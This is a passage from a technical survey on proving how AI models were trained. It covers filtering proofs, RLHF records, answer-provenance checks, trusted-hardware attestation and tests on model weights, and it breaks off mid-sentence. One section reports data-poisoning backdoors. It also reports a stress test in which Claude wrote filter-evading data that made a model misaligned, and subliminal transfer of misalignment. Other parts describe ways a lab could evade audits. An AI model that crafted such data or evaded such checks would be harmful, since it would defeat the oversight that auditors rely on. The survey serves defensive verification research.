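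The design also excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. The choice of parts depends on the data, so the specification can't fix the sequence of operations in advance. This leaves out many leading models, including Kimi K2, the predecessor of the model that Cursor used. The design doesn't cover reinforcement learning after pre-training either. In the four-stage pipeline, it would provide evidence only for PreTrain.

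## Data filtering and preference training, the stages hardest to prove

Replay and zero-knowledge proofs work best on pre-training and fine-tuning, where the lab can fix all the data before the stage begins. Filtering and RLHF, the first and last stages, are harder to prove. A proof of filtering has to account for documents the lab threw away. RLHF depends on people's opinions, which nobody can recompute, and on answers the model writes during the stage, so a proof has to account for both.

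### The filtering relation

Let D be a list of documents, C a classifier that gives each document a score, and t the lowest score that passes. The lab commits to all three. The filtered dataset F should then be the list of every document d in D with C(d) ≥ t, in the original order. A proof has to show two things:

- Everything in F comes from D and passes.
- Everything in D that passes is in F.

Part of the first claim takes little computation to prove. For each item in F, the lab gives its position in D and a Merkle path. If D holds a billion documents, each path is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Valid paths show that every item in F comes from D, and if the positions always increase, no item appears twice.

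Membership proofs can't establish the second claim, that the lab kept every document that passed the filter. Suppose D has ten documents, seven of them pass, and two of those seven criticise the lab's biggest customer. The lab leaves out these two and commits to the other five. All five have valid membership proofs and passing scores, but these don't show that two passing documents are missing.

The verifier can catch the removal by counting. The lab proves whether each document in D passes, and the proof adds up the passes. If F holds only passing documents, never uses a position twice, and is as long as that total, no passing document can be missing. In the example, the total is seven but F has only five items. The drawback is that the lab has to prove a score for every document, including the ones it rejected.

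Even a complete proof takes C and t as given. A lab that has already seen D can train the classifier to give low scores to whatever the lab wants to remove, and the proof will still be valid. A sound scheme therefore has to treat the classifier as the output of another declared pipeline, with its own records.

Deduplication, which removes repeated text, is harder to prove because whether a document stays depends on the rest of the collection. Exact copies are manageable. The lab sorts the documents' hashes, which puts equal ones side by side, and keeps the first of each group. To show that the sorted list h′ is a rearrangement of the original list h, it proves at a random number β that

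(β − h₁)(β − h₂)…(β − hₙ) = (β − h′₁)(β − h′₂)…(β − h′ₙ)

It then proves that each hash is at least as large as the one before and that it kept one document from each group.

When a lab removes near-copies, the documents it keeps can depend on the order in which it checks them. Suppose P resembles Q and Q resembles R, but P doesn't resemble R. Checking them in the order P, Q, R keeps P and R, while starting with Q keeps only Q. The specification therefore has to fix the order as well as the measure of resemblance. A billion documents make about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, too many to compare, so practical systems first group documents with similar fingerprints and compare only within groups. The proof has to cover this grouping too.

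Deduplication gives the lab another way to remove a document. If the lab puts a slightly altered copy earlier in D, a correct run keeps the copy and deletes the original. The filtering proof is still valid, and only someone who searches D could notice the substitution.

### The cost of a billion classifier calls

The closest measured proof times are for reward models, which read a text and return a score, much as a filter's classifier does. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) prove that a score came from a committed reward model. They tested models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens. Each proof took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds to produce and 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to verify.

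At those speeds, proving one score for each of a billion documents would take a single prover about 1,600 to 6,500 years. If the prover is one graphics card at $2 per hour, the proofs would cost between $28 million and $115 million, comparable to the cost of a large training run. Verifying the proofs one at a time would take another 61 to 162 years, although recursion could combine them.

Many real filters use classifiers with far fewer than a billion parameters, so these figures are probably too high for them, though it is hard to say by how much. The slowest proof took only about four times as long as the fastest, although the largest model had eight times as many parameters as the smallest and the longest text was eight times as long as the shortest. Much of the work may therefore be fixed, and a classifier a hundred times smaller might take more than a hundredth of the time to prove.

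*VRMaaS* would also need changes before it could prove that a filter was applied correctly. Its proof begins after the software has split the text into tokens and turned them into numbers, so a lab could score one document and attach the score to another unless the verifier repeats that step on the real text. The proof also covers a rounded version of the reward model. That version agreed with the original on which of two texts was better in 93.5–99% of pairs, so a document near the threshold could pass under one version and fail under the other. The specification should name the rounded classifier as C.

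Liao, Xi and colleagues also show that a valid proof can easily be attached to the wrong claim. They changed the details accompanying an ordinary proof of inference, such as which request or model it was for, and the proof stayed valid after all six kinds of change they tried. *VRMaaS* rejects such changes because its verifier checks those details along with the computation.

Spot checks would take much less computation. The lab commits to D, F and a pass or fail for every document, then the auditor picks documents at random and the lab must prove their scores. If the lab wrongly removed 1% of the documents, 459 proofs give a 99% chance of catching it, and one prover could produce them in 6 to 26 hours. If it wrongly removed only 1,000 documents out of a billion, the same chance requires 4.6 million proofs, which would take one prover 7 to 30 years.

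*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* takes a more limited approach. Its committed manifest lists data sources, licences, preprocessing and quotas. But the quota proofs cover only the examples that reached training, so they give no evidence about what the preprocessing removed.

### A training proof joined to a data check

A system on a much smaller scale shows how a data check and a training proof can fit together. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, considers a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training on stolen customer records. Showing the records to an auditor might itself breach privacy law. The protocol works for linear and logistic regression:

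1. The bank turns each of its records into a 48-byte key and commits to all the keys in a "zero-knowledge set". This lets it prove later that a given key is in the set, or that it isn't, without revealing anything else about the set.
2. Before training, the company publishes two groups of commitments to its own data table, one for the columns and one for the rows.
3. It proves each training step using the column commitments.
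4. The auditor derives a key from each row commitment, and the bank proves whether that key is in its set.

A plain Merkle root does not provide a proof of absence. A filter could use such a proof for a blocklist, by committing to a set of banned documents and proving that no training document is among them. The match has to be exact, though, because changing one value in a record gives it a different key, and the altered record counts as absent.

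Sharma timed the training proof on up to 256 records of credit card customers, each with up to 23 features. In the largest test, each step of logistic regression took 3.1 seconds to prove and 0.5 seconds to verify, with a proof of about 80 kilobytes. Each proof about a key was about 20 kilobytes and took at most around 12 milliseconds. For all 30,000 customers in the dataset, Sharma estimates six minutes per step, or ten hours for 100 steps, and only 16 kilobytes of proof per step. That proof size cannot be right, because the proof was already 80 kilobytes for 256 records and grows with the dataset.

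In another test, the company's dataset had 4,096 records, and between 5% and 100% of them came from the bank. The auditor classified every record correctly. The test included no forged proofs, so it shows only that the protocol works when everyone follows it.

Sharma points out that such a company could cheat by committing to one dataset in the columns and a different one in the rows. It would pass both checks because nothing ties the column commitments to the row commitments. This is the linking problem again, within a single stage. The suggested remedy is to require the two groups of commitments to agree at one random entry, which has to be a random point on the polynomials that encode the table. If it were just a random cell, the check would almost always miss a single swapped record.

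### The RLHF specification

RLHF usually has two parts. First, people choose between pairs of answers, and the lab trains a reward model to predict their choices. Then the language model, known as the policy, answers a series of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The specification has to fix everything in this table, or the rule that produces it:

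| Item | Can a verifier recompute it? |
|---|---|
| Prompts and their order | Yes, from a committed list and a seed |
| People's choices between answers | No |
| Reward model | Yes, by replaying its training on the recorded choices |
| Policy version behind each answer | No, but the verifier can test whether the declared version fits the answer |
| Policy's answers | Only with the same weights, sampling seeds and settings, and nearly identical arithmetic |
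| Scores | Yes, by running the reward model |
| Choice of which answers to discard | Yes, if the lab also keeps the discarded ones |
| Weight updates | Yes, from the answers and scores |

People's choices are the hardest item to prove, because the same person might choose differently the next day. The best available evidence is a signature that each person adds when choosing, which should cover the prompt, both answers, the choice, the time and a running number. The signature prevents the lab from changing the choice later. The running number exposes deletions. Without it, the lab could quietly drop the choices it disliked, just as it could drop documents from D.

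A signature doesn't show that the person was honest or careful. It doesn't even show that a person was involved, because a lab could create a thousand keys and use them to sign a thousand invented opinions. A sound scheme would need somebody other than the lab to issue the keys.

Some reinforcement learning does not rely on people choosing between answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, describes training in which a program grades each answer, for example by running code that the model wrote. This stage needs no reward model, and a verifier can recompute every grade. The specification has to include the grading program and its reference answers, because anyone who edits them controls the rewards. This works for mathematics and programming, but no such program can determine which of two replies is kinder or more tactful.

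### Checking which model wrote the answers

No published system appears to prove a complete RLHF stage. *VRMaaS* comes closest, but it covers only the scores, not the policy's answers or the updates. Researchers have made more progress on checking that the answers came from the declared policy.

#### TOPLOC

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the numbers that a model computes just before it chooses a token. For every 32 tokens, the machine running the model records the 128 largest of these numbers and their positions in 258 bytes. A checker later runs the finished text through the declared weights and compares the results with the record. The checker can process the whole text in one pass, so checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. The method uses the largest numbers because differences between graphics cards mostly affect the small ones.

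The checker rejects a record if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in rough size, or if the finer differences are too large. Honest runs on different GPUs and software differed in at most 28. At least 125 differed when another model had written the text, and at least 67 differed when someone had secretly added a short instruction to praise tacos. The method made no mistakes in these tests.

Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning is much harder for *TOPLOC* to detect. This is the most important case for provenance, because a lab could briefly fine-tune the policy without declaring it, then collect answers from the altered version. *TOPLOC* also doesn't check how the machine chose its tokens, so a cheaper model could write the text and the declared model could then process it to produce a valid record.

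A zero-knowledge proof would be stricter but much slower. *TOPLOC* cites an earlier system, zkLLM, that needs 986 seconds per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, and estimates that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days. This assumes a separate proof for every token. A single proof over the finished text should take far less time, for the same reason that *TOPLOC*'s check is fast.

#### INTELLECT-2

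The first large test was a reinforcement learning run by the company Prime Intellect, described in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025). The run trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 285,000 mathematics and programming tasks. Volunteers' computers generated the answers, and a trusted cluster updated the weights. Each round used 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 prompts. Sending out new weights took about 14 minutes, so the volunteers worked with a policy that was at least two steps old. A record of such a run therefore has to state which version of the policy produced each answer.

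The validators ran several checks:

- A *TOPLOC* record had to match the declared weights.
- A seed determined each volunteer's prompts, so nobody could pick easy ones.
- An answer could end early only if the model gave ending there a probability above 10%.
- The probabilities of the chosen tokens had to look like normal sampling. A second cluster of very unlikely tokens suggested that a smaller model had written the text.

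Making the records slowed the volunteers' machines by about 1%, and checking a random subset of the answers usually took less than a minute. The system penalised and removed volunteers whose work failed the check.

These checks protect an honest trainer from dishonest volunteers, but proof of provenance has to guard against a dishonest trainer. An auditor could run the same checks on a lab's own answers, but would need access to every policy version that generated any of them. The checks on rewards were also weak. The only one Jaghouar and colleagues list is that each reported value lies within set limits, and a false grade could easily pass it.

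In a run with a reward model, *VRMaaS* could replace that check with a proof. With 4,096 answers per round, one prover would need 57 to 234 hours to prove each round's scores. Those times are for texts of up to 1,024 tokens, while *INTELLECT-2* allowed about 32,000.

The run also filtered answers. If all 16 answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so the system discards the group and collects more. A lab could misuse this step by generating more answers than it declares and keeping those that push the model in an undeclared direction. The kept answers would still pass *TOPLOC*, because they would all have come from the declared policy. To rule this out, the lab has to commit to all the answers, including the discarded ones, and prove that it applied the declared rule, as with the documents in D.

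#### Later checks

Other systems have since built on the same idea. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes grail Proof, which stores a four-byte summary of 32 internal values for every token and adjusts its tolerance to suit the hardware.

*Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) checks the tokens themselves. A language model gives every possible next token a score and normally picks among them at random, favouring high scores. In this system, a coordinator fixes the randomness in advance by assigning a random number to each possible token, and the machine must choose the token with the highest sum of score and random number. If the numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, the model still picks each token with its usual probability.

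Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5, and their random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9. The sums are 2.1 and 2.4, so the machine has to choose the second token. The trainer repeats the calculation with its own copy of the model. Small rounding differences rarely change which sum is larger, so honest machines should nearly always choose the same token as the trainer. When the choices differ, the trainer uses its own as the training target.

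Tests on a 9-billion-parameter model counted only positions where the choice of token was in real doubt. Honest machines matched the trainer at about 98.5% or more of these positions, while machines running a heavily compressed model matched it at about 85%. The system rejects answers with less than 90% agreement. In October and November 2026, Fanucci and El Hassani used the system to train the model for 158 steps on 15.75 billion tokens from 161 accounts, with 97.9% agreement.

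The 90% limit is too loose to identify the exact policy version. In one test, a policy eight updates out of date still agreed with the trainer at 94.9% of positions. An undeclared fine-tune that changed the policy by a similar amount would probably pass too. An auditor could set a stricter limit for a lab that promises to use the latest weights on known hardware, but not for an open network where delays are normal.

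Each time the coordinator adopts a policy version, it publishes a commitment to the secret used to generate the random numbers. It reveals the secret more than 16 versions later, and an auditor who had the weights could then recheck old answers. But the coordinator picks the secret, so a provenance scheme would need randomness from outside the lab, as it does for training seeds.

### Poisoned data that passes a correct filter

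Filtered data can be harmful even when the filtering proof is valid, because C can give harmful documents good scores. Three sets of experiments show how this can happen and what an audit of the filter would have to examine.

Souly, Rando and colleagues ran the experiment with 250 malicious documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained models of several sizes from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens, including planted documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Poisoning during fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the pre-training runs don't show whether more complex backdoors would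 need more documents.

If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, a filter's error rate can be misleading. If an attacker places 25,000 poisoned documents on the web, a filter that catches 99% of them will still let about 250 through. Reading a random sample doesn't help much. An auditor would have to sample about 18 million documents from a collection of a billion to have a 99% chance of including at least one of the 250, and would then have to recognise it. A better test is to plant known examples in D and count how many reach F, though this measures only how the filter handles the kinds of poison the auditor thought of.

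An attacker may also write the data to get past the filter. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic. The researchers told the company's model, Claude, to write training data that would pass a safety screen but still make a small research model misaligned, and they let it practise against the screen. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play.

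This practice matters for the audit because a dataset looks the same in F whether it passed on the first attempt or the thousandth. The lab should therefore log every submission to the filter, including failures, and limit the number of attempts. A zero-knowledge proof would let the lab keep the classifier secret from outsiders, but it wouldn't stop an employee or an AI system inside the lab from testing data against the classifier.

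In some cases the text may contain nothing that a filter could recognise. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed every answer that was not a plain list and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. In another experiment, the lists came from a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had deliberately misaligned. They removed numbers with sinister associations, but the model trained on the lists still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open-ended questions, while the original GPT-4.1 gave none. The effect largely disappeared when the model that wrote the lists and the model trained on them had different bases.

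A classifier that sees only the text can't reliably block such data. The filter also needs a record of which model wrote each document, as Banerjee and Aarne propose, and that record should include the model's base. The verifier can't derive this information from the text, so it needs a signature or a *TOPLOC*-style record made when the document was written. If the model that wrote a document shares a base with the model in training, its pipeline needs a provenance proof too.

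In RLHF, the model that generates the answers always shares a base with the model being trained, because the policy learns from its own answers. If a lab secretly fine-tuned the generating model, the released model might pick up any trait this introduced, even though every recorded update was correct. Cloud and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning, so it is an open question whether this happens in reinforcement learning. It would also be hard to catch, because existing checks on answers are worst at detecting a slightly altered copy of the declared policy.

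## Evidence from trusted hardware

A chip that signs a statement about the program it ran can provide evidence for filtering and RLHF in the same way as for pre-training. The lab runs each stage once inside protected hardware, so nobody has to prove a billion classifier scores or reproduce the model's answers. The verifier has to trust the chip, its maker and anyone with physical access to it instead.

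### From a measured program to a signed report

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and detects tampering with it. Older enclaves hold a single program, while newer ones, such as Intel's TDX, hold a whole virtual machine. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a system on TDX whose signed reports name the inputs and output of a training stage:

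1. The processor hashes the software as it loads it into the enclave. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
2. Whoever wants the evidence sends the name of an operation, such as fine-tuning, along with the inputs and a fresh challenge, which stops the lab from reusing an old report.
3. The program in the enclave reads the inputs into protected memory and hashes them there.
4. It runs the operation and hashes the output.
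5. It writes the operation, the challenge and all the hashes into a field that the report reserves for the program's own data. The processor adds the measurement and seals the report with a key that software can't read.
6. A special Intel enclave checks the seal and signs the report with a key that Intel has certified.

The verifier checks the signature, then checks that the measurement matches that of a program it has inspected and that the other hashes match the lab's commitments. The hardware attests only to which program was running. That program wrote the data hashes into its field, so a verifier that hasn't inspected the program doesn't know what they mean.

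Training also needs a GPU, and an ordinary one outside the enclave could return false results. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre chips can start in a protected mode, sign a report on their own firmware and settings, and exchange encrypted data with the enclave. Chantasantitam and colleagues include the GPU's report in their evidence.

Large datasets are a further difficulty because they stay on a disk that the lab controls. The lab could let the program hash the honest file and then swap it before training starts. The system therefore hashes each record at the moment it reads it. Training usually reads records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash, so the system multiplies the hashes together modulo a large prime:

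h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × h(d₃, 3) × …

Here dᵢ is record i. The product is the same whatever order its factors are multiplied in, and the verifier can tell from the position numbers whether the lab has moved records on the disk. The product doesn't fix the order in which training uses the records, so the verifier has to derive that from the program and its seed.

Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on one H100. Hashing and reporting made the runs at most about 2% longer. Preprocessing a text dataset took 60% longer because each record needs so little other work, but hashing took about 2.5 milliseconds per record. At that rate, hashing a billion documents would take 29 days on one processor core, while zero-knowledge proofs of a billion reward-model scores would take one prover at least 1,600 years. The attested program would still have to run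 the classifier, but at normal speed. These overheads don't include any slowdown from the enclave itself, because the comparison runs also took place inside one.

### Joining the reports into a chain

Each report lists a stage's input files and its output file, so the linking check works as it does for any other record. If the lab secretly trains W₁ into W₁′ before fine-tuning, the check fails, because the program reports the hash of the file it reads and the lab can't substitute the hash of W₁.

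*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) includes the hash of the previous signed record in each new one, so a verifier can follow the hashes from the last record back to the raw data.

### Inputs that the report leaves out

The chain fails if a program accepts a file and doesn't report it. Suppose the pre-training program has an option to load starting weights, and its report covers only the dataset and the finished model. The lab could train a model in secret, load it as the starting weights, and run a few updates on the declared data. The report would be genuine and its hashes correct, but it would have been just as valid for any other starting weights, so it would prove little about where the model came from.

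A sound program has to hash everything in the stage specification and anything that arrives over the network. To confirm this, the verifier needs the source code and a way to rebuild the software image and get the same measurement. The verifier also has to check for settings files that can contain code, because the measurement of the main program wouldn't cover that code.

If the verifier knows nothing about a file's contents, a reported hash shows only that the lab used one fixed file, which could contain anything. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore have the verifier compare hashes with reference values from a trusted authority.

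### Atlas and AICert

Atlas, from Intel Labs, is a design for attesting a whole pipeline. A client program runs beside each stage, hashes its inputs and outputs, records what the stage did and signs the record. A transparency log stores these signed records and the expected hashes of approved files and software. Before a stage uses an input, a verification service checks the input's signature and hash, then the hardware evidence for the stage that produced it, and then its history as far back as the verifier requires.

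Spoczynski and colleagues added a prototype to Kubeflow, a common system for running machine-learning pipelines. They tested it while fine-tuning BERT, a small language model, and a search-ranking model built on base models of about two billion parameters. Training overhead stayed under 8%. Their article for Intel, *Building Trust in AI*, gives a range of 6–8%, which includes signing, updating the log and hardware attestation. Neither account gives the training times or dataset sizes behind these figures, so the figures are weak evidence about larger runs.

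Atlas is designed to run the code for every stage inside an enclave. Its BERT prototype covered fine-tuning to deployment, with isolated environments for the attention calculations and weight updates, but it started from a pre-trained model. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that Atlas also leaves work on the GPU outside the protected area, and that it hashes whole files, so the lab could swap a dataset after the hash.

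AICert is the demonstration that Aguirre and Millet describe, built by the startup Mithril Security with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. It fine-tunes a model on a rented Microsoft Azure machine and uses the registers of a Trusted Platform Module. Software can't overwrite these registers. It can only extend them:

new value = H(old value, new measurement)

According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, AICert puts the hashes of the inputs in one register and the hashes of the outputs in another. The other registers cover the server's certificate and the software that loaded at startup. The module then signs all the values, which binds the finished weights to the base model, dataset, settings and software. The training software has no outside connection during fine-tuning, so it can't fetch an undeclared model. The network rules are part of the measured system,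 so changing them changes the register values.

Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* tells users to check some input files against SHA-1 hashes. Researchers have produced different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a sound version would use a stronger function such as SHA-256.

AICert uses a virtual module, which the cloud company supplies as software, and Mithril Security lists that company as a trusted party. Microsoft explains that on Azure's confidential virtual machines, a report signed by the processor also covers the virtual module's key. AICert's default machine uses an A100, a GPU that predates NVIDIA's enclaves, and Aguirre and Millet named Azure's confidential GPUs as their next step. So the certificate is good evidence of which software started, but it doesn't show that the hardware kept the cloud operator out.

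The published examples for both projects use small models. The sample in Mithril Security's *AICert* fine-tunes TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, on a test dataset of about 2,000 examples. As of May 2025, AICert's code had not changed since June 2024. That August, RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* listed it as still under development and advised against using it in production.

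### Training across many GPUs

CPU enclaves alone are too slow for large models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a study in which GPUs were on average 12 times as fast as CPUs. GPU enclaves avoid most of this slowdown because calculations inside the chip run at nearly full speed. The remaining delay comes from encrypting data as it moves between chips.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, measured how much trusted hardware slows training on four GPUs, each holding a full copy of the model. After each batch, the GPUs combine their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. This takes 2(n − 1) rounds for n GPUs, or six for four GPUs, and in each round every GPU must encrypt what it sends and check what it receives. Protected training took 8.68 times as long as unprotected training on average, and 41.6 times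 as long for GPT-2-XL. Sending fewer, larger packets reduced the GPT-2-XL slowdown to 3.03 times.

Later measurements show a much smaller slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. For a 41-billion-parameter model, an update took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 seconds without it, an increase of 13%. The increase was 11% for a mixture-of-experts model and 24% when the first model used 8-bit arithmetic. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. The earlier study split training between GPUs differently, so newer chips may explain only part of the improvement.

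Large runs also need many machines. GPUs normally send data straight to the network card, but NVIDIA's protected mode blocks this. The data has to go through the CPUs at both ends, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training between machines, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If many eight-GPU machines each held a full copy of the 41-billion-parameter model, each GPU would send about 20 gigabytes of gradients per update, at two bytes per weight. That would add at least two seconds to an update of about 16 seconds, unless the machines can calculate and send at the same time. An emerging standard for attaching devices to enclaves would allow direct transfers again.

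NVIDIA says its newer Vera Rubin system extends protection across a full rack of 72 GPUs. This would bring more of the traffic between GPUs inside one protected system, but the largest training runs use many racks.

Speed is one problem. Another is that a verifier would need evidence that all the machines worked on the same run and exchanged the right gradients. Spoczynski et al. and Chantasantitam et al. both leave this to future work.

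Training can also run on ordinary GPUs, with a processor enclave checking their work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* does this checking after training, by recomputing selected blocks. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), the enclave takes part throughout training. It holds the weights, optimizer state and random numbers, sends the heavy gradient calculations to an untrusted GPU, and recomputes a random sample of the results. Because the enclave applies every weight update, a step could be inserted only through a false gradient that the sample missed.

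### Snapshots of the weights taken by the chips

Even perfect reports about one model can't show that the lab didn't train an undeclared branch on other machines. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes making every large AI chip keep a trace of what it trained:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software briefly stops the work and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the lab's storage.
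2. It hashes the copy and keeps the hash where the lab can't alter it, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. For each snapshot the verifier examines, the lab supplies hashes of the data, settings and checkpoints of the run that produced it.
4. The two sides replay parts of that run on a small cluster that they both trust, so the verifier never sees the data or weights.
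5. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips to look for tampering and for missing logs.

An international register of chip owners would make it harder for a lab to train on chips the verifier doesn't know about. Taking snapshots at random times matters because a lab that knew when the next one was due could load false weights just before it.

The design is meant for very large runs. Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors must check to have a 90% chance of finding a trace of a forbidden run within a month of its end, if each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. For a lab with 100,000 chips and a run of about 10²⁵ operations, they must check 771 chips a year. For a run the size of GPT-3's, they must check about 24,300.

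Undeclared fine-tuning can be far smaller than that. If a lab fine-tunes a copy of its model for one day on eight chips, the expected number of snapshots is 0.8, and the chance of there being none is e^(−0.8), or 45%. The lab could also use older chips that lack the logging software, or chips exempt from monitoring. Shavit expects some would have to be exempt, because nobody has a reliable way to distinguish AI training from other scientific computing on the same hardware.

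Parts of the scheme have precedents. NVIDIA has used signed chip software to limit cryptocurrency mining. With Choi and Duvenaud, Shavit later developed proof-of-training-data, an attempt at the replay in step 4. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose network taps that would record training from outside the chip. FlexHEG, a newer design for building such guarantees into the hardware, was still a proposal when *The Open-Weight Paradox* discussed it in April 2026.

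### Trust in the maker and the operator

The chip maker creates or certifies the keys that sign every report. A dishonest maker, or a government that could compel one, could sign a report about training that never happened. This is a serious concern if the verifier is a rival country. Shavit recommends open designs for the part of the chip that holds the keys, so that outsiders can look for backdoors. They would also need to know that the factory built the chip to that design.

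An outsider who extracts a key from one genuine chip can forge reports too. Published attacks fall into two broad groups. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from indirect signs of a chip's activity. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite several that can leak keys. Physical attacks tamper with the hardware, for example by placing a device between the processor and its memory.

The makers mainly respond that they don't promise to prevent such attacks. According to Lee and colleagues, NVIDIA's security model for GPU enclaves excludes side channels. Intel's researchers exclude both side-channel and physical attacks from the security model for Atlas. Chantasantitam and colleagues used automated tools to verify that a dishonest lab can't forge their reports, but the verification has similar exclusions. They suggest adding software defences against side channels.

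These exclusions are easier to accept when a customer uses an enclave to keep data secret from a cloud company, which is the main use of enclaves today. In a provenance claim, the lab itself may be the one cheating. A lab that rents machines has no physical access to them and would need the cloud company's help to forge evidence, but one that owns its data centre can spend months attacking a chip in private. Shavit notes that security specialists generally expect attestation to fail against someone with unlimited physical access. The proposed remedy is to inspect the chips, because most such attacks damage them in ways that are very hard to hide.

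Where the hardware is sound, attestation gives broader coverage than replay at a far lower cost than proof:

| | Attested training | Sampled replay | Zero-knowledge proof of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | The measured program ran from start to finish | The sampled steps give the recorded results | Every update follows the stated rules |
| Who else sees the data and weights | Nobody | Usually whoever repeats the steps | Nobody |
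| Who can check it | Anyone who trusts the maker and operator | Someone with the data, weights and suitable hardware | Anyone |
| Example of the cost | 13% more time per update (Asad and Grunseid) | 14.3% more computation for a 5% audit (Su and colleagues) | A proof takes 137 times as long as the update (Liao and colleagues) |
| How a false claim could pass | A stolen key or altered hardware | False steps outside the sample or within the tolerance | A flaw in the proof system |

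A verifier could replay a random sample of steps from an attested run. If the lab had used a stolen key to sign an invented history, many of the steps would be false, so a small sample would probably expose the forgery, but it would usually miss a single forged update.

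## Statistical tests on the finished model

Replay, zero-knowledge proofs and attestation depend on records that the developer makes during training. When those records don't exist or the developer refuses to share them, the verifier has only the weight file or only the model's answers. Researchers have developed statistical tests for both situations, mostly to catch people who use a model or a dataset without permission.

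Most of these tests produce a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if a "null hypothesis" is true. The null hypothesis is usually that the two things being compared have no connection, so a tiny p-value is strong evidence that they are connected.

### Two sets of weights with a common origin

A network starts from random numbers, and traces of them survive training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models had independent random starts. Two models trained on identical data from different random seeds count as independent, and a model trained to imitate another model's answers counts as independent of that model.

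Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit has its own row of weights. The order of the units doesn't affect the layer's output, so unrelated models have no reason to keep similar units in the same positions. The test has four steps:

1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how closely each unit's weights in one resemble each unit's weights in the other.
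2. Pair the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the positions of the paired units, r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference in position within pair i.
4. Convert r to a p-value and combine the p-values of all the layers.

If every unit pairs with the one in the same position, r is 1. With five units this happens by chance once in 120 times, and with thousands of units it practically never does.

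Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which make 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with negligible p-values. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 but was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. Comparing the models' predictions was much less reliable. CodeLlama is a fine-tune of Llama 2, yet its predictions differed from Llama 2's more than those of two unrelated models did.

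To check for false alarms, the experimenters trained two models on the same data from different seeds. The p-values were between 0.64 and 0.82 at four points in training, so the test correctly found no connection.

This version assumes that nobody has reordered the units to hide a connection. A more robust version pairs the units twice, using two parts of the layer that must keep the same order, and checks whether the pairings agree. It has no exact guarantee, but its results for 141 pairs of unrelated models were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. It still recognised a descendant of Llama 2 after the experimenters replaced one of its feed-forward layers and trained the replacement from scratch. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers in turn.

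Comparing the finished model's weights with those of other models can partly verify a lab's claim about where training started. If the lab says it started from random weights but actually started from a public model, the comparison should reveal this. It would miss a private starting model, because the verifier would not have that model's weights. It also can't show whether one model was fine-tuned from the other or both descend from a third.

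Later methods for making these comparisons require fewer resources. *modelDNA* (2026) samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model, and can estimate the proportions in a model made by averaging several others. It treats a false accusation as the worst error. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares seven methods on small models of known ancestry and, like Zhu and colleagues, counts a model trained on another's outputs as unrelated to it. These tests therefore aren't expected to detect that a lab trained its model on the outputs of an undeclared one.

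### The order in which a model saw its data

A model's answers can also show that it was derived from another model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using the tendency of language models to retain recent training text better than older text. The original developer needs its own training examples, in the order they were used, and the ability to query the suspect model. The memorisation test in proof-of-training-data uses the same effect but needs the lab's checkpoints.

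The test statistic is the Spearman correlation between two lists:

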